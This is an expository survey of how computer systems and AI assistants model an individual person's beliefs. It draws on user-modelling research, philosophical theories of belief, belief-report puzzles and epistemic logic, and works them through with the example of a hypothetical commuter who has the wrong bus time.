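# How AI systems represent what individual people believe

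## What a model of a person's beliefs is

A user model is whatever a computer system stores or computes about a particular person and uses in dealing with them. The idea goes back at least to Grundy, a 1979 program by Elaine Rich that recommended books. Today, tutoring programs, chat assistants and programs that simulate survey answers all depend on some kind of user model. Part of the model represents what the person believes, including their mistaken beliefs, and this part is often the hardest to get right.

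Ana, a hypothetical commuter, believes that the 8:00 bus still runs, although it now leaves at 7:40. She also supports a carbon tax, at about 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. These are rather different kinds of fact about her, and a system that deals with her might have a use for either or neither.

### Belief, credence and knowledge

To believe something, in the technical sense, is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives ordinary examples, such as that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. The technical sense implies neither doubt nor faith, though "I believe" often suggests one or the other in everyday English, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, note the same usage in Urdu and Swahili. A person can hold a belief without thinking about it or ever having put it into words. Ana has presumably never considered whether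 her bus leaves before noon, but if someone asked, she would agree at once that it does.

Beliefs guide action together with desires. Ana leaves the house at 7:50 because she believes a bus comes at 8:00 and wants to catch it. On a public holiday she has the same belief but stays in bed because she doesn't want to catch the bus.

People also hold beliefs more or less firmly. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 (certain that the claim is false) and 1 (certain that it is true). The traditional way to measure it is with a bet. Suppose someone offers Ana a ticket that pays $1 if a bus turns up at 8:00 and nothing otherwise. If the most she would pay for it is 90 cents, her credence that the bus will turn up then is 0.9. Plain belief is coarser. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* says a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or withhold judgement. Philosophers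 disagree about whether believing a claim is just having a high enough credence in it. Someone building a user model still has to choose whether to record a belief as a yes-or-no entry or a probability.

Knowledge, on the traditional account, is belief that is both true and justified. Ana believes that the 8:00 bus runs, but it doesn't, so she doesn't know it, even though the belief seems to her like any of her others. In *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (1988), Kass and Finin argued that a system has no access to objective truth and so cannot separate what its user knows from what the user merely believes. They treated "knowledge" and "belief" as interchangeable. For the same reason, a program cannot establish that a belief is false. A travel program can detect only that Ana's belief conflicts with its own timetable. If that timetable is last year's and still lists the 8:00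 bus, the program will count Ana as right and her neighbour, who knows the bus doesn't run, as mistaken.

### Preferences, traits and demographic facts

Ana is mistaken if she believes something false, but not if she wants something that fails to happen. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, and it is the usual way to tell beliefs from desires and preferences. A trait such as punctuality is a lasting tendency that helps to predict what Ana will do, but it is not a view about anything, so it cannot be true or false. Demographic facts, such as her age or the number of her children, are true of her whatever she thinks about them.

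User models have always mixed these together. In 1988, Kass and Finin sorted the contents into goals and plans, capabilities, attitudes, and knowledge or belief. Kobsa's *User Models and Discourse Models*, from the same year, listed the user's "objective situation" (such as marital status) alongside goals, prior knowledge and false beliefs. *User Profile with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a profile as a set of labelled entries for things like demographic details, interests, behaviours and preferences. Its examples don't include beliefs, but the definition doesn't rule them out.

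A system can store a fact about a person without representing what the person believes. In *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (1988), Wahlster imagined a payroll database in which a Mr. Jones looks up his own bonus. The database returns 40, but Wahlster denied that this answer relied on a user model, because he wanted to reserve the term for explicit assumptions about the user. That definition is probably too narrow for language models, which may carry information about a person without a separate list of assumptions. Even under a looser definition, though, the database does not model Mr. Jones's beliefs about his bonus, because it contains the amount but no information about whether he thinks it is 40.

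Ana's view of the carbon tax can be worded as a belief (there should be a carbon tax) or as a preference (she wants one). Researchers tend not to worry about the distinction. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, took votes from a debating website and turned each one into a proposition plus an attitude, "agree" or "disagree". The resulting statements include "Climate change is a hoax" and "Euthanasia should be legal", as well as a claim about the value of bishops in chess. This seems fine for predicting people's answers, but it means that a study of "beliefs" may largely concern opinions that can't be checked against facts. Predicting those well is little evidence that a system can cope with a factual error. Ana's 70 measures how strongly she favours the tax and isn't a credence of 0.70, since she may be quite certain that her support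 is lukewarm.

### What three systems would need to know about Ana

Suppose a tutoring program is teaching Ana the revised bus timetable. The simplest user model is a checklist that marks each fact in the course material as known or not known. Kass and Finin call this an overlay model. It is easy to build and often effective, but they judge its basic assumption, that a learner's knowledge is a subset of the system's, to be "quite wrong". Ana's entry for the morning bus would be marked "not known", which leaves out the specific wrong time she has in mind, a detail the tutor could use. What they call a perturbation model can also represent beliefs that differ from the course material. Ideally, the tutor would also know the cause of the error. If Ana is using last year's timetable, she is probably wrong about other buses too, but if she misread one line, she needs only one correction.

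The user model also has to change as the conversation goes on. In one of Wahlster's examples, a student tells a tutoring program that San Francisco is the capital of California, and the program records this as the student's belief. After correcting the student, the program must remove that belief, and once it has named Sacramento, it can add the new one. The transcript stays the same because the student did say San Francisco. Similarly, when Ana accepts the new time, the system should remove "8:00" from her user model but keep it in the log.

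A travel assistant has a different problem, since Ana may never state her belief. Kass and Finin describe Allen and Perrault's study of a railway station information booth, where a traveller asks only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" and the attendant replies "Gate 10." The attendant has inferred the traveller's goal (catching or meeting the train) and the likely obstacle (finding it). Suppose Ana asks which stop the 8:00 bus leaves from. By the same reasoning, "Stop C" would be a cooperative reply, but she would still miss the bus. The assistant has to identify the false belief in her question as well as her goal, but it doesn't need to know her views on carbon taxes.

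Both programs need to store the departure time, 7:40, separately from the time Ana believes it to be, 8:00, so that neither overwrites the other. Kobsa's design kept the system's own beliefs about the subject in one compartment and its beliefs about the user's beliefs in another.

A survey simulator predicts a person's answers, such as the number Ana would give if asked about the carbon tax. It doesn't need to distinguish her answer from the correct one, because there is no correct answer. In recent work, the simulator is often a "digital twin", a language model that receives one real person's data and predicts that person's answers. It needs information that distinguishes Ana from other respondents, such as her earlier answers on fuel prices.

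### Where the model can sit

The most familiar place to store a model of a person's beliefs is a written profile, such as a form, a database record, or a sentence that an assistant saves and rereads later. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of how such systems store information, points out that people can trace a decision back to a particular entry. Users can also correct or delete entries. But written notes can be ambiguous. "Ana takes the 8:00 bus" might record a fact about transport or one of Ana's beliefs, and a program that rereads the note in a month can't tell which.

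A user model can also consist of fitted numbers in a statistical model. A tutoring program might store a probability of 0.2 that Ana has mastered the new timetable and revise it after each exercise. A survey model might predict 68 for the carbon tax by multiplying her age and each of her earlier answers by a weight derived from other people's answers, then adding up the results.

The remaining place is inside a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a nursery rhyme. After "Mary had a little", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and "lamb" should rank near the top. During training, the network makes such predictions over enormous quantities of text. After each one, a procedure compares the prediction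 with the actual next word and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make that word more likely next time. To produce an answer, the model picks a probable word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Further training makes it follow instructions reliably enough to serve as an assistant.

The prompt is the text given to the model, which can include a question, the conversation so far, and notes about the user. In one prompt, Malone and colleagues listed a man's background (23, married, libertarian, agnostic) and some of his earlier stances, including his doubts about cryptids and his view of an X-Men film's chances against the Avengers. They then asked whether he would agree that one needs a God to explain the creation of the universe. The model's output was that he would not.

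The network converts the words of a prompt into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists step by step before it produces new words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls these intermediate numbers activations and stresses how hard they are to decode. Activations depend on the text being processed, while the network's weights normally stay the same from one user to the next. So if Ana mentions the 8:00 bus in passing and the assistant later adjusts its advice, the information about her belief must have passed through the activations, even if no one wrote it down.

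Real products use these places in combination. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposed design for assistants with memory, shows how a user's preference for code examples over prose could be stored as a readable note, as a change to a model's weights, or as hidden states that usually vanish when the session ends. A preference stored in the weights works smoothly but leaves the user little to inspect. A note has no effect until a program puts it in a prompt and the network turns it into activations, so the model may not use a note about Ana even if it is correct.

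### Two difficulties with the evidence

No one observes a belief directly. Ana's presence at the bus stop at 7:55 is good evidence that she expects a bus at 8:00, but she might be meeting a friend or be early for the 8:20. Her actions depend on everything else she believes and wants. People may also be unwilling to say what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet. Bets can also fail to reveal beliefs. Jackson cites Eriksson and Hájek's case of a Zen monk who is confident about which mountain he is looking at but indifferent to every wager. Any study that scores a system on "what Ana believes" is therefore scoring it against a proxy, usually an answer she gave on one particular day.

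The other difficulty is that most of what a system can guess about Ana comes from information about other people. Say the average answer to the carbon tax question is 66. A program that predicts 66 for every respondent misses Ana's answer by only four points, so it seems accurate even though it uses no information about her. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, trace much of the accuracy that simulation studies report to such averages. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality questionnaires, also warns that a low average error is not by itself evidence of individualised behaviour.

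If half the regular passengers missed the notice about the new timetable, an assistant does well to mention 7:40 to all of them. But that reminder is based on passengers in general rather than on anything known about Ana, and her neighbour, who read the notice, would get it too. A system that represents Ana's own belief should predict that she will follow the old timetable and her neighbour the new one. Rare beliefs and private mistakes are therefore unusually informative tests, since the average person is a poor guide to them.

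Each kind of evidence addresses these difficulties differently. Theory can define what would count as Ana having the belief and what a coherent record of it would look like, but it cannot show that any machine has such a record. Early systems kept user models that a person could read line by line, so they show what designers found they had to record. Survey studies use real people and can measure how closely a system matches one of them, provided the scoring first removes the average answer. In controlled tests, the researcher invents a character and stipulates what she believes, so the right answer is certain, but Ana is fictional.

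Researchers can measure a language model's activations to establish that it contains information about a user, but they have to alter the activations to find out whether the model's output depends on that information. They can also observe what deployed assistants record about their users, though a saved note may be wrong, out of date, or about something other than belief. Experiments can compare what happens to people when a system acts on a model of their beliefs with what happens when it has no such model, which in Ana's case would mean checking whether she catches the bus.

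## Theory: what philosophers take a belief to be

A programmer might record one of Ana's beliefs as a database entry of the form `believes(Ana, p)`, where p is a claim, such as that a bus leaves at 8:00. Philosophers usually describe belief in much the same way, as a propositional attitude, which is a stance that a person takes towards a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. But philosophers disagree about what has to be true of Ana for the entry to be correct.

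Philosophers' theories of belief explain what it is for a person to believe something, not how a computer should store a description of that belief. A programmer who thinks that beliefs are habits can still use a database, because a sentence can describe a habit. But the theory does affect which facts about the person the description has to capture.

### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that Ana believes the bus leaves at 8:00 if her mind contains a representation with that content and the representation plays the role of a belief. Jerry Fodor, one of the view's most prominent defenders, thought these representations were sentences in an innate "language of thought" shared by the whole species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H2O and looks it up when someone asks which elements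 water contains. The robot must also be able to use the sentence to draw conclusions and make plans. Ana's stored "8:00" would explain both why she leaves home at 7:50 and why she answers "eight" when a colleague asks about the bus, since she retrieves the same item each time.

Fodor also argued that the representations have parts. Anyone who can think that the bus is behind the tram can normally think that the tram is behind the bus. Shared components would easily explain this, which is hard to account for if each thought is a separate, unstructured state. The overlay models that Kass and Finin described are unstructured in this way, with one tick-box per fact. A user model based on Fodor's view would build its contents from reusable parts and also record which of them Ana can call up and when.

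Dispositionalists think the internal structure of a mind is irrelevant to whether someone has a belief. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is in his head, but it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops this idea in detail. People associate each belief with a cluster of tendencies, which he calls its dispositional stereotype, and having the belief means matching that cluster closely enough. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to look there when she wants a beer (acting), to be surprised if there is none (feeling) and to conclude that the fridge isn't empty (reasoning). No single tendency is necessary or sufficient. Schwitzgebel compares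 beliefs to personality traits such as being hot-tempered, which is nothing more than having the relevant tendencies.

Older dispositional theories had difficulty with the fact that behaviour also depends on a person's other beliefs and desires, as when Ana stays in bed on a public holiday. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he isn't trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states. He also allows for excuses. A man who is too stingy to offer his guest a beer still believes he has one, and if Ana is in bed with flu at 7:50, her absence from the bus stop doesn't count against her believing there is an 8:00 bus. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could write a complete list of such excuses. This makes his account hard to program, because the user model would have to store many tendencies and the circumstances in which each one shows.

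Interpretationists, chiefly Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, also emphasise behaviour, but they focus on how an observer tries to make sense of it. Dennett points out that we can predict a diver's path through the air from physics alone, and a jogger's rising pulse from knowing what hearts are for. To predict that a woman will board up her windows, it helps to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming, wants to protect her house and will act rationally. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. On his view, she has the belief if attributing it to her, along with other beliefs and desires, captures a pattern in her behaviour that the other two methods miss.

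Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out the speaker's meanings, beliefs and desires together. On this approach, Ana's database entry can't be judged apart from her other beliefs and desires. Her arrival at the stop at 7:55 fits a belief in an 8:00 bus and a wish to catch it, but it also fits a belief in a 7:40 bus and a wish to miss it. More evidence will usually favour one combination over the other. But both philosophers accept that incompatible interpretations may sometimes remain equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is right. The user model would then be an interpretation of Ana as a whole, and might occasionally have to include two incompatible interpretations.

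### Saying one thing and doing another

Suppose Ana reads the new timetable on Sunday evening and tells her sister that the bus now leaves at 7:40. On Monday she leaves home at 7:50 as usual. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) discusses Schwitzgebel's similar case of Ben, a commuter who reads an email about a closed bridge but sets off towards it the next morning.

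Schwitzgebel thinks some questions about belief, such as whether Ben believes the bridge is closed, may have no yes-or-no answer. He calls these cases "in-between" believing. His fullest example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely defends him when her husband raises the subject, feels suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in certain moods would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel says that once someone has described how she acts, feels and reasons in each situation, there is nothing more to find out about what she "really" believes. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) applies the same account to people who sincerely affirm racial equality but often act otherwise.

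Schwitzgebel argues that replacing the yes-or-no entry with a credence doesn't solve the problem, and he seems to be right. On some occasions Geraldine is quite confident that her son smokes, and on others she is quite confident that he doesn't, so a credence of 60 per cent would misdescribe her. If a system gave Ana a credence of 0.5 in the 7:40 departure, we would expect her to hedge when her sister asks, and perhaps to check the timetable before leaving, but she does neither. A yes-or-no entry for 7:40 would match what she says on Sunday but not what she does on Monday, and an entry for 8:00 would match only what she does on Monday.

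Representationalists reply that a person can store a belief and fail to retrieve it. Moore and Botterill take this distinction from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, two recent defenders of the view, and argue that Schwitzgebel's examples differ in kind. A man who can no longer recall an old friend's name but can pick it out of a list has stored the belief but has trouble retrieving it. Another man, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates, has two conflicting beliefs, and the setting determines which one guides him. Ben is harder to classify, because an older belief about his best route may still control his driving, or he may fail to retrieve the new one and fall back on habit.

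This seems to be the best reason for designers of user models to take representationalism seriously, because different causes call for different responses. If Ana has stored "7:40" but doesn't think of it when she is half asleep, a reminder at 7:15 will probably get her onto the bus. If she suspects that the notice was a hoax, she needs evidence that it's real. Schwitzgebel could answer that a complete list of her dispositions would include how she responds to reminders. That's true, but a system that has only seen her miss one bus has to guess the rest of the list, and it can base its guesses on a hypothesis about why she missed it.

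Schwitzgebel objects that nobody knows enough about the mind to define belief as a stored representation. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), he considers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's argument that stored representations explain how beliefs cause behaviour, while dispositions merely describe the pattern. He compares it to insisting that extraverts must have an internal switch set to "E". He accepts that something inside people explains why they fetch beer, but sees little evidence that it is typically a stored item with the same content as the belief. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he says he would abandon dispositionalism if cognitive scientists found the structure a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

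He also thinks representationalism can lead to odd conclusions about what people believe. Mandelbaum holds that someone who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it, even after rejecting it as obviously false, because the mind has stored the sentence and it has begun to have effects. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe the underlying theory that people accept claims automatically but need effort to reject them. If this theory is right, a faithful user model would need an entry for every claim Ana reads, including those she rejects. Few designers would want that, though they might have reason to worry about false claims that Ana has read and dismissed.

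### Beliefs without words

Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. She is unlikely to store each of these beliefs separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representationalists usually answer that she stores a few beliefs explicitly and holds others implicitly, perhaps because she could quickly derive them from what she has stored. Since "quickly" is a matter of degree, there is no sharp line between what she implicitly believes and what she could merely work out.

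A database has the same problem. If it contains only what Ana has said, a missing entry is weak evidence that she lacks the belief. For example, she believes that her bus leaves before noon but has never mentioned it. If the program adds everything that follows logically from her entries, it will list theorems she has never heard of as her beliefs, a difficulty known in formal models of belief as logical omniscience.

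Some patterns of behavior don't follow from anything stored. Dennett's example is a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early, although its programmers never wrote such a rule or anything that quickly implies it. Similarly, suppose a person, Ana, always sits on the left of the bus, out of the morning sun, and has never thought about why. A representationalist can deny that she believes the left side is shadier, but this will seem wrong if she would be surprised to find the sun there. If the representationalist instead counts the pattern itself as a belief, it is hard to see how the theory differs from dispositionalism.

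There may also be no good sentence to replace p. Moore and Botterill point out that people have beliefs about what coffee smells like and what their friends look like. Any verbal description of a friend's face would also fit many strangers, yet we would never mistake those strangers for the friend. They conclude that beliefs come in several formats, which strengthens representationalism but makes the familiar picture of sentences in a "belief box" look too simple.

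Other philosophers have proposed that some beliefs are like maps. Moving a mountain on a map automatically changes its distance from the coast, whereas someone who edits one sentence in a list has to work out which others to change. In a map-like model of Ana's beliefs about her morning, changing her expected departure would also change her expected arrival at work. That is convenient if she has thought the change through, but a list of sentences makes it easier to represent someone who has accepted the new departure time and still expects to arrive at the old time.

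### Inconsistent beliefs kept apart

In 1982, David Lewis used himself as an example of someone with inconsistent beliefs. He had once believed that a street and a nearby railway line were roughly parallel, but also that one ran north-south and the other east-west. He explained the inconsistency by proposing that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent in itself, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions.

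Robert Stalnaker also accepts fragmentation, and his theory of content shows why it is useful. He takes the content of a belief to be the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which it is true. This works well for half-formed beliefs. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" without fully understanding it can rule out some of the worlds in which he isn't one, and she rules out the rest as she learns more. But if a person's beliefs contradict each other, no possible world fits all of them, so a single set of worlds can't describe what she believes. Fragmentation solves this problem by giving each fragment of her beliefs its own set.

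Ana's database needs something similar. If it contains both "leaves at 7:40" and "leaves at 8:00", a program that reasons by classical logic can derive any statement from the contradiction, including that Ana believes things she doesn't. The programmer could have the newer entry replace the older one, but then the system would predict that she will be at the stop by 7:40 on Monday. It would be better to keep both entries and record that she uses one in conversation and the other on sleepy mornings.

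Representationalists tend to think the fragments are literally separate stores of beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini contrast this with the older idea that beliefs form a single web, in which a change anywhere can affect everything else. They add that a person may have several copies of one belief in different fragments. If so, correcting Ana once may change only one copy. Wahlster's tutoring program removed a student's mistake from the user model after correcting him. A tutor that did the same for Ana might delete "8:00" while she still has another copy of that belief.

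Schwitzgebel denies that anyone can fully believe both halves of a contradiction. A person can't have the overall pattern of both an extravert and an introvert, and Schwitzgebel thinks the same goes for believing and disbelieving that men and women are intellectually equal. To make sense of a man who supposedly believes both, one has to explain in which respects he acts like an egalitarian and in which like a sexist, and after that, saying he has two beliefs adds nothing. Whichever side of this dispute is right, a user model has to specify the situations in which a person acts each way.

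### The believer's words and the system's

An entry also has to refer to things, and Ana may refer to them differently than the system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* traces the puzzle this creates to an 1892 paper by Gottlob Frege. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. Normally, whatever is true of a thing under one name is true of it under another. But it seems that Hammurabi could have believed that Hesperus often rose in the evening without believing that Phosphorus did. *Propositional attitude statements* (Taylor, 1998) explains that many philosophers conclude that a belief report doesn't simply attribute a property to the object it mentions. Others have defended theories on which a name contributes only the thing it names to the meaning of a sentence. These theories appear to imply that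 Lois Lane, who believes Superman is strong, believes the same of Clark Kent, whatever she would say about him.

Database designers often adopt the second group's view without meaning to. It is good practice to give each thing a single identifier, so if "the airport express" and "Line 9" are the same bus, the program files both under `line_9`. Suppose Ana knows that the airport express stops at the hospital but doesn't know that it is Line 9. The database will record that she believes Line 9 stops there. An assistant that relies on this entry may tell her to take Line 9 to a hospital appointment without explaining that it goes there.

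A report of someone's belief can keep the believer's own description of a thing or replace it with the reporter's. In W. V. Quine's example, Ralph sees a man in a trenchcoat and concludes that the man is a spy. The man is the mayor, but Ralph doesn't know that. Ralph believes *of* the mayor that he is a spy (a *de re* report), but he doesn't believe that "the mayor is a spy" (a *de dicto* report), and would sincerely deny it. Philosophers have since argued about whether reports divide so neatly, but the contrast is useful here.

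If the company has moved Ana's 8:00 bus to 7:40 and she hasn't noticed, it is true *de re* that she believes the 7:40 bus leaves at 8:00. Read *de dicto*, the same sentence gives her the absurd belief that a bus leaving at 7:40 leaves at 8:00. An assistant needs the *de re* version to find her mistake, since the new timetable doesn't list an 8:00 bus. It also needs a *de dicto* report, which keeps her own description of the bus, to understand her when she asks where "the 8:00" stops. So each entry should identify the bus and include Ana's description of it.

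Even that isn't always enough. *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* (Lewis, 1981) retells Saul Kripke's story of Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a famous city called Londres and decides that "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an unattractive part of London, learns English from his neighbours and comes to agree that "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city, or takes back what he said in French.

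If an assistant talked to Pierre in both languages and kept its notes in English, it would have excellent evidence for recording both that he believes London is pretty and that he believes London is not pretty. The notes would attribute contradictory beliefs to him, yet Pierre could be a leading logician. Logic alone can't reveal his error, because he lacks a piece of information. Kripke offers no solution in *A Puzzle About Belief* and says only that any account of belief must eventually deal with the puzzle. The puzzle can also arise without translation. In a companion case, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a politician with the same name, and wrongly takes them for two people.

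Lewis used Pierre to refute a natural theory of belief reports, which has three parts:

- "Pierre believes that London is pretty" says that he has a belief whose object is the proposition expressed by "London is pretty".
- That proposition is true in exactly those possible worlds where London is pretty.
- Beliefs are inconsistent if there is no possible world in which they are all true.

Since London can't be both pretty and not pretty in the same world, the theory implies that Pierre is inconsistent, but he isn't. To find the faulty part, Lewis describes a world in which the beautiful city Pierre heard about was Bristol, renamed in honour of a Sir Ogdred Londer, while London had decayed into slums. Everything is the same for Pierre as in the real world, and he would not be surprised to learn that he lived there. All his beliefs are true in that world, but London is ugly. So the object of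 his belief can't be the proposition that London is pretty, and Lewis rejects the first part of the theory. Pierre's belief is about whatever plays a certain role for him, such as being the city he heard about in France.

Lewis doesn't claim to have a complete analysis, but a programmer can still use the idea. Pierre's file should have one item for the city he heard about and another for the city he lives in, with his opinions attached to each. The system should keep the fact that both are London among its own beliefs until Pierre finds out, when it can merge the two items. A representationalist can say that he had two mental representations of one city all along. Schwitzgebel suggests that Pierre is another in-between case, with some but not all of the tendencies of someone who believes London is ugly. But a system that talks to him still needs to record which tendencies go with which city.

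### Can two people share an entry?

A system could save space by storing a claim once and linking it to everyone who believes it. Whether this is legitimate depends on what determines a belief's content. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ani and Sanjay both say that salmon are fish, but Ani thinks that whales are fish too. Atomists would normally say that they have the same belief about salmon. Holists hold that a belief's content depends on a broad range of the person's other beliefs, so Ani's and Sanjay's beliefs about salmon differ slightly.

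The holist's argument is a slippery slope. Ani's views about fish could become stranger and stranger until, by "fish", she meant any animal in regular contact with Martians. By then she and Sanjay clearly wouldn't share a belief, but no single step looks like the point where they stopped sharing one. Against holism, Shakespeare and a modern doctor surely both believed that blood is red, although they disagreed about nearly everything else about blood. A holist could say that some differences matter less than others, but nobody has produced an influential account of which ones. Fodor's view that beliefs are stored sentences fits atomism better, since a sentence can be stored whatever else is stored. Dispositionalists and interpretationists tend towards holism.

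A system can decide when sharing is safe without settling this. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether they were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. It is fine to say that she believes the Pilgrims landed there in 1620 when predicting her score on a quiz about dates, but not when predicting what she will conclude about Europeans in America.

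Ana and her neighbour might likewise both agree that there should be a carbon tax, though Ana assumes that only factories would pay and her neighbour expects petrol prices to rise. A single entry linked to both of them is enough to predict that each will tick "agree", but not that Ana's support may collapse when petrol prices rise. So the system can store the claim once, provided that it stores each person's related beliefs separately and doesn't assume that they will draw the same conclusions from the claim.

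### What would count as success

Suppose a system predicts correctly that Ana will be at the stop at 7:55. A representationalist would want to know whether it made the prediction by identifying the content that she has stored and uses. A good test would be to change that content. If someone tells Ana the new time, the system should be able to work out which of her plans will change and whether she is likely to forget the new time by morning.

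For a dispositionalist, a system that correctly predicts 7:55 has captured one of the many dispositions that make up Ana's belief. It should also predict what she would say about the bus, whether an empty road at 8:05 would surprise her, and whether she would conclude at 7:45 that she had time for coffee. Success is a matter of degree, and predicting her answers to questions is only part of it. Schwitzgebel warns psychologists that questionnaires capture what people say rather than how they generally act, at least for attitudes that should show in how they live. A digital twin that reproduces Ana's answer of 70 on the carbon tax has therefore captured one of her dispositions.

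An interpretationist would judge the beliefs and desires that the system attributes to her together, by how simply and accurately they predict what she does. Two systems could attribute different sets of beliefs and desires to her and do equally well. A program that averaged her past arrival times might also predict 7:55, but it presumably wouldn't count as modelling her belief, because it attributes no beliefs or desires to her.

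The same disagreement applies to whether the system represents Ana's belief. A representationalist will look for an internal state that means "Ana thinks the bus leaves at 8:00" and affects the output. Researchers search for such states in language models with probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. A dispositionalist could check, without looking inside, whether the system warns Ana about the change, expects her to be late if she misses the warning, and stops mentioning it once she has adjusted. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that much of the older literature credited machines with beliefs only under a sufficiently dispositional theory. They think large language models may qualify under more theories if their internal representations turn out to be complex enough.

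## Theory: logics and probability models of one person's beliefs

A program that has recorded a few of Ana's beliefs may need to infer others from them, or to infer what she believes from what she does. Logic can help with the first task, and probability theory can help with both. Both approaches start by assuming that Ana reasons better than any real person, and much of the research consists of relaxing that assumption.

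### Belief as truth in every compatible world

The standard logic of belief goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. It adds an operator, B, to ordinary logic, so that `B_Ana p` reads "Ana believes that p". Hintikka assumed that an attitude like belief divides all possible worlds into those that accord with it and those that don't, though he called this "slightly oversimplified", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*. On this assumption, Ana believes p if p is true in every world compatible with what she believes.

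The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with two claims, that a hen is in a yard and that a dog is. The same can be done with the claims that Ana's bus leaves at 8:00 and that it stops at the hospital. Each claim can be true or false, so there are four possible worlds. Ana is sure the bus leaves at 8:00 but has no idea whether it stops at the hospital, so two worlds are compatible with her beliefs. The bus leaves at 8:00 in both, so she believes that it does. It stops at the hospital in only one, so she neither believes nor disbelieves that it stops there. The bus actually leaves at 7:40, and the model represents her mistake by leaving the actual world out of those two. In the corresponding logic of knowledge, the actual world must always be among the compatible ones, because nobody can know something false.

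The definition leads to logical omniscience. Suppose Ana believes p, and p logically implies q. Then p is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. Since q is true in every world where p is, q is also true in all of those worlds, so by the definition she believes q. The same argument works if q follows from several of her beliefs together. Under the definition, she also believes every logical truth, since those are true in all worlds.

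Say Ana believes that the bus leaves at 8:00, that the ride takes 35 minutes and that her shift starts at 8:30. According to the model, she also believes that she will be late. But Ana may never have done the sum, and an assistant that relied on the model would have no reason to warn her. The model also implies that anyone with contradictory beliefs believes everything, because no world fits those beliefs and so every claim is trivially true in all the worlds that do.

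Hintikka offered two answers to the problem of logical omniscience, but Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that both fail. Computer scientists had a practical reason to look for other answers, since they wanted to describe programs and users with limited time to reason.

### Explicit belief and limited deduction

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, replaced the single operator with two. Ana's explicit beliefs are the relatively few she actually holds, and her implicit beliefs include everything that follows from them. Omniscience is harmless for implicit beliefs, because it follows from what Ana believes that she will be late, whether or not she has noticed.

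To stop explicit beliefs from spreading in the same way, Levesque replaced possible worlds with "situations", which can leave a claim undecided or make it both true and false. In ordinary logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. So a situation that makes p both true and false can make both p and "if p then q" true without making q true. Ana can therefore explicitly believe p and "if p then q" without explicitly believing q.

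This blocks the proof, but it's a strange explanation of why Ana hasn't noticed that she will be late, because she isn't entertaining a situation in which the bus both leaves at 8:00 and doesn't. It also still allows some unwanted inferences. If she explicitly believes that the bus leaves at 8:00, she explicitly believes that it leaves at 8:00 or the permafrost is melting, even if she has never heard of permafrost. Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* deals with this by adding awareness. Roughly, a person needs to be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it.

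Kurt Konolige's repair is closer to how programs work. In Konolige (1983), *A Deductive Model of Belief*, and a thesis the following year, a believer has two parts: a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete. Ana believes whatever she can derive from her base set using her own rules:

`B_Ana p` is true if and only if p is in the closure of Ana's base set under Ana's rules.

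Suppose Ana's base set contains "if there are roadworks, the bus skips Elm Street" and "the bus doesn't skip Elm Street". Someone with a full set of logical rules would conclude that there are no roadworks. If Ana's only rule is to infer q from "if p then q" and p, she can't reach that conclusion, so she doesn't believe it. She would believe it if she had the missing rule. This is a more natural account of her ignorance than Levesque's, and a tutoring program could use it to tell whether a student lacks a fact or the rule needed to use it.

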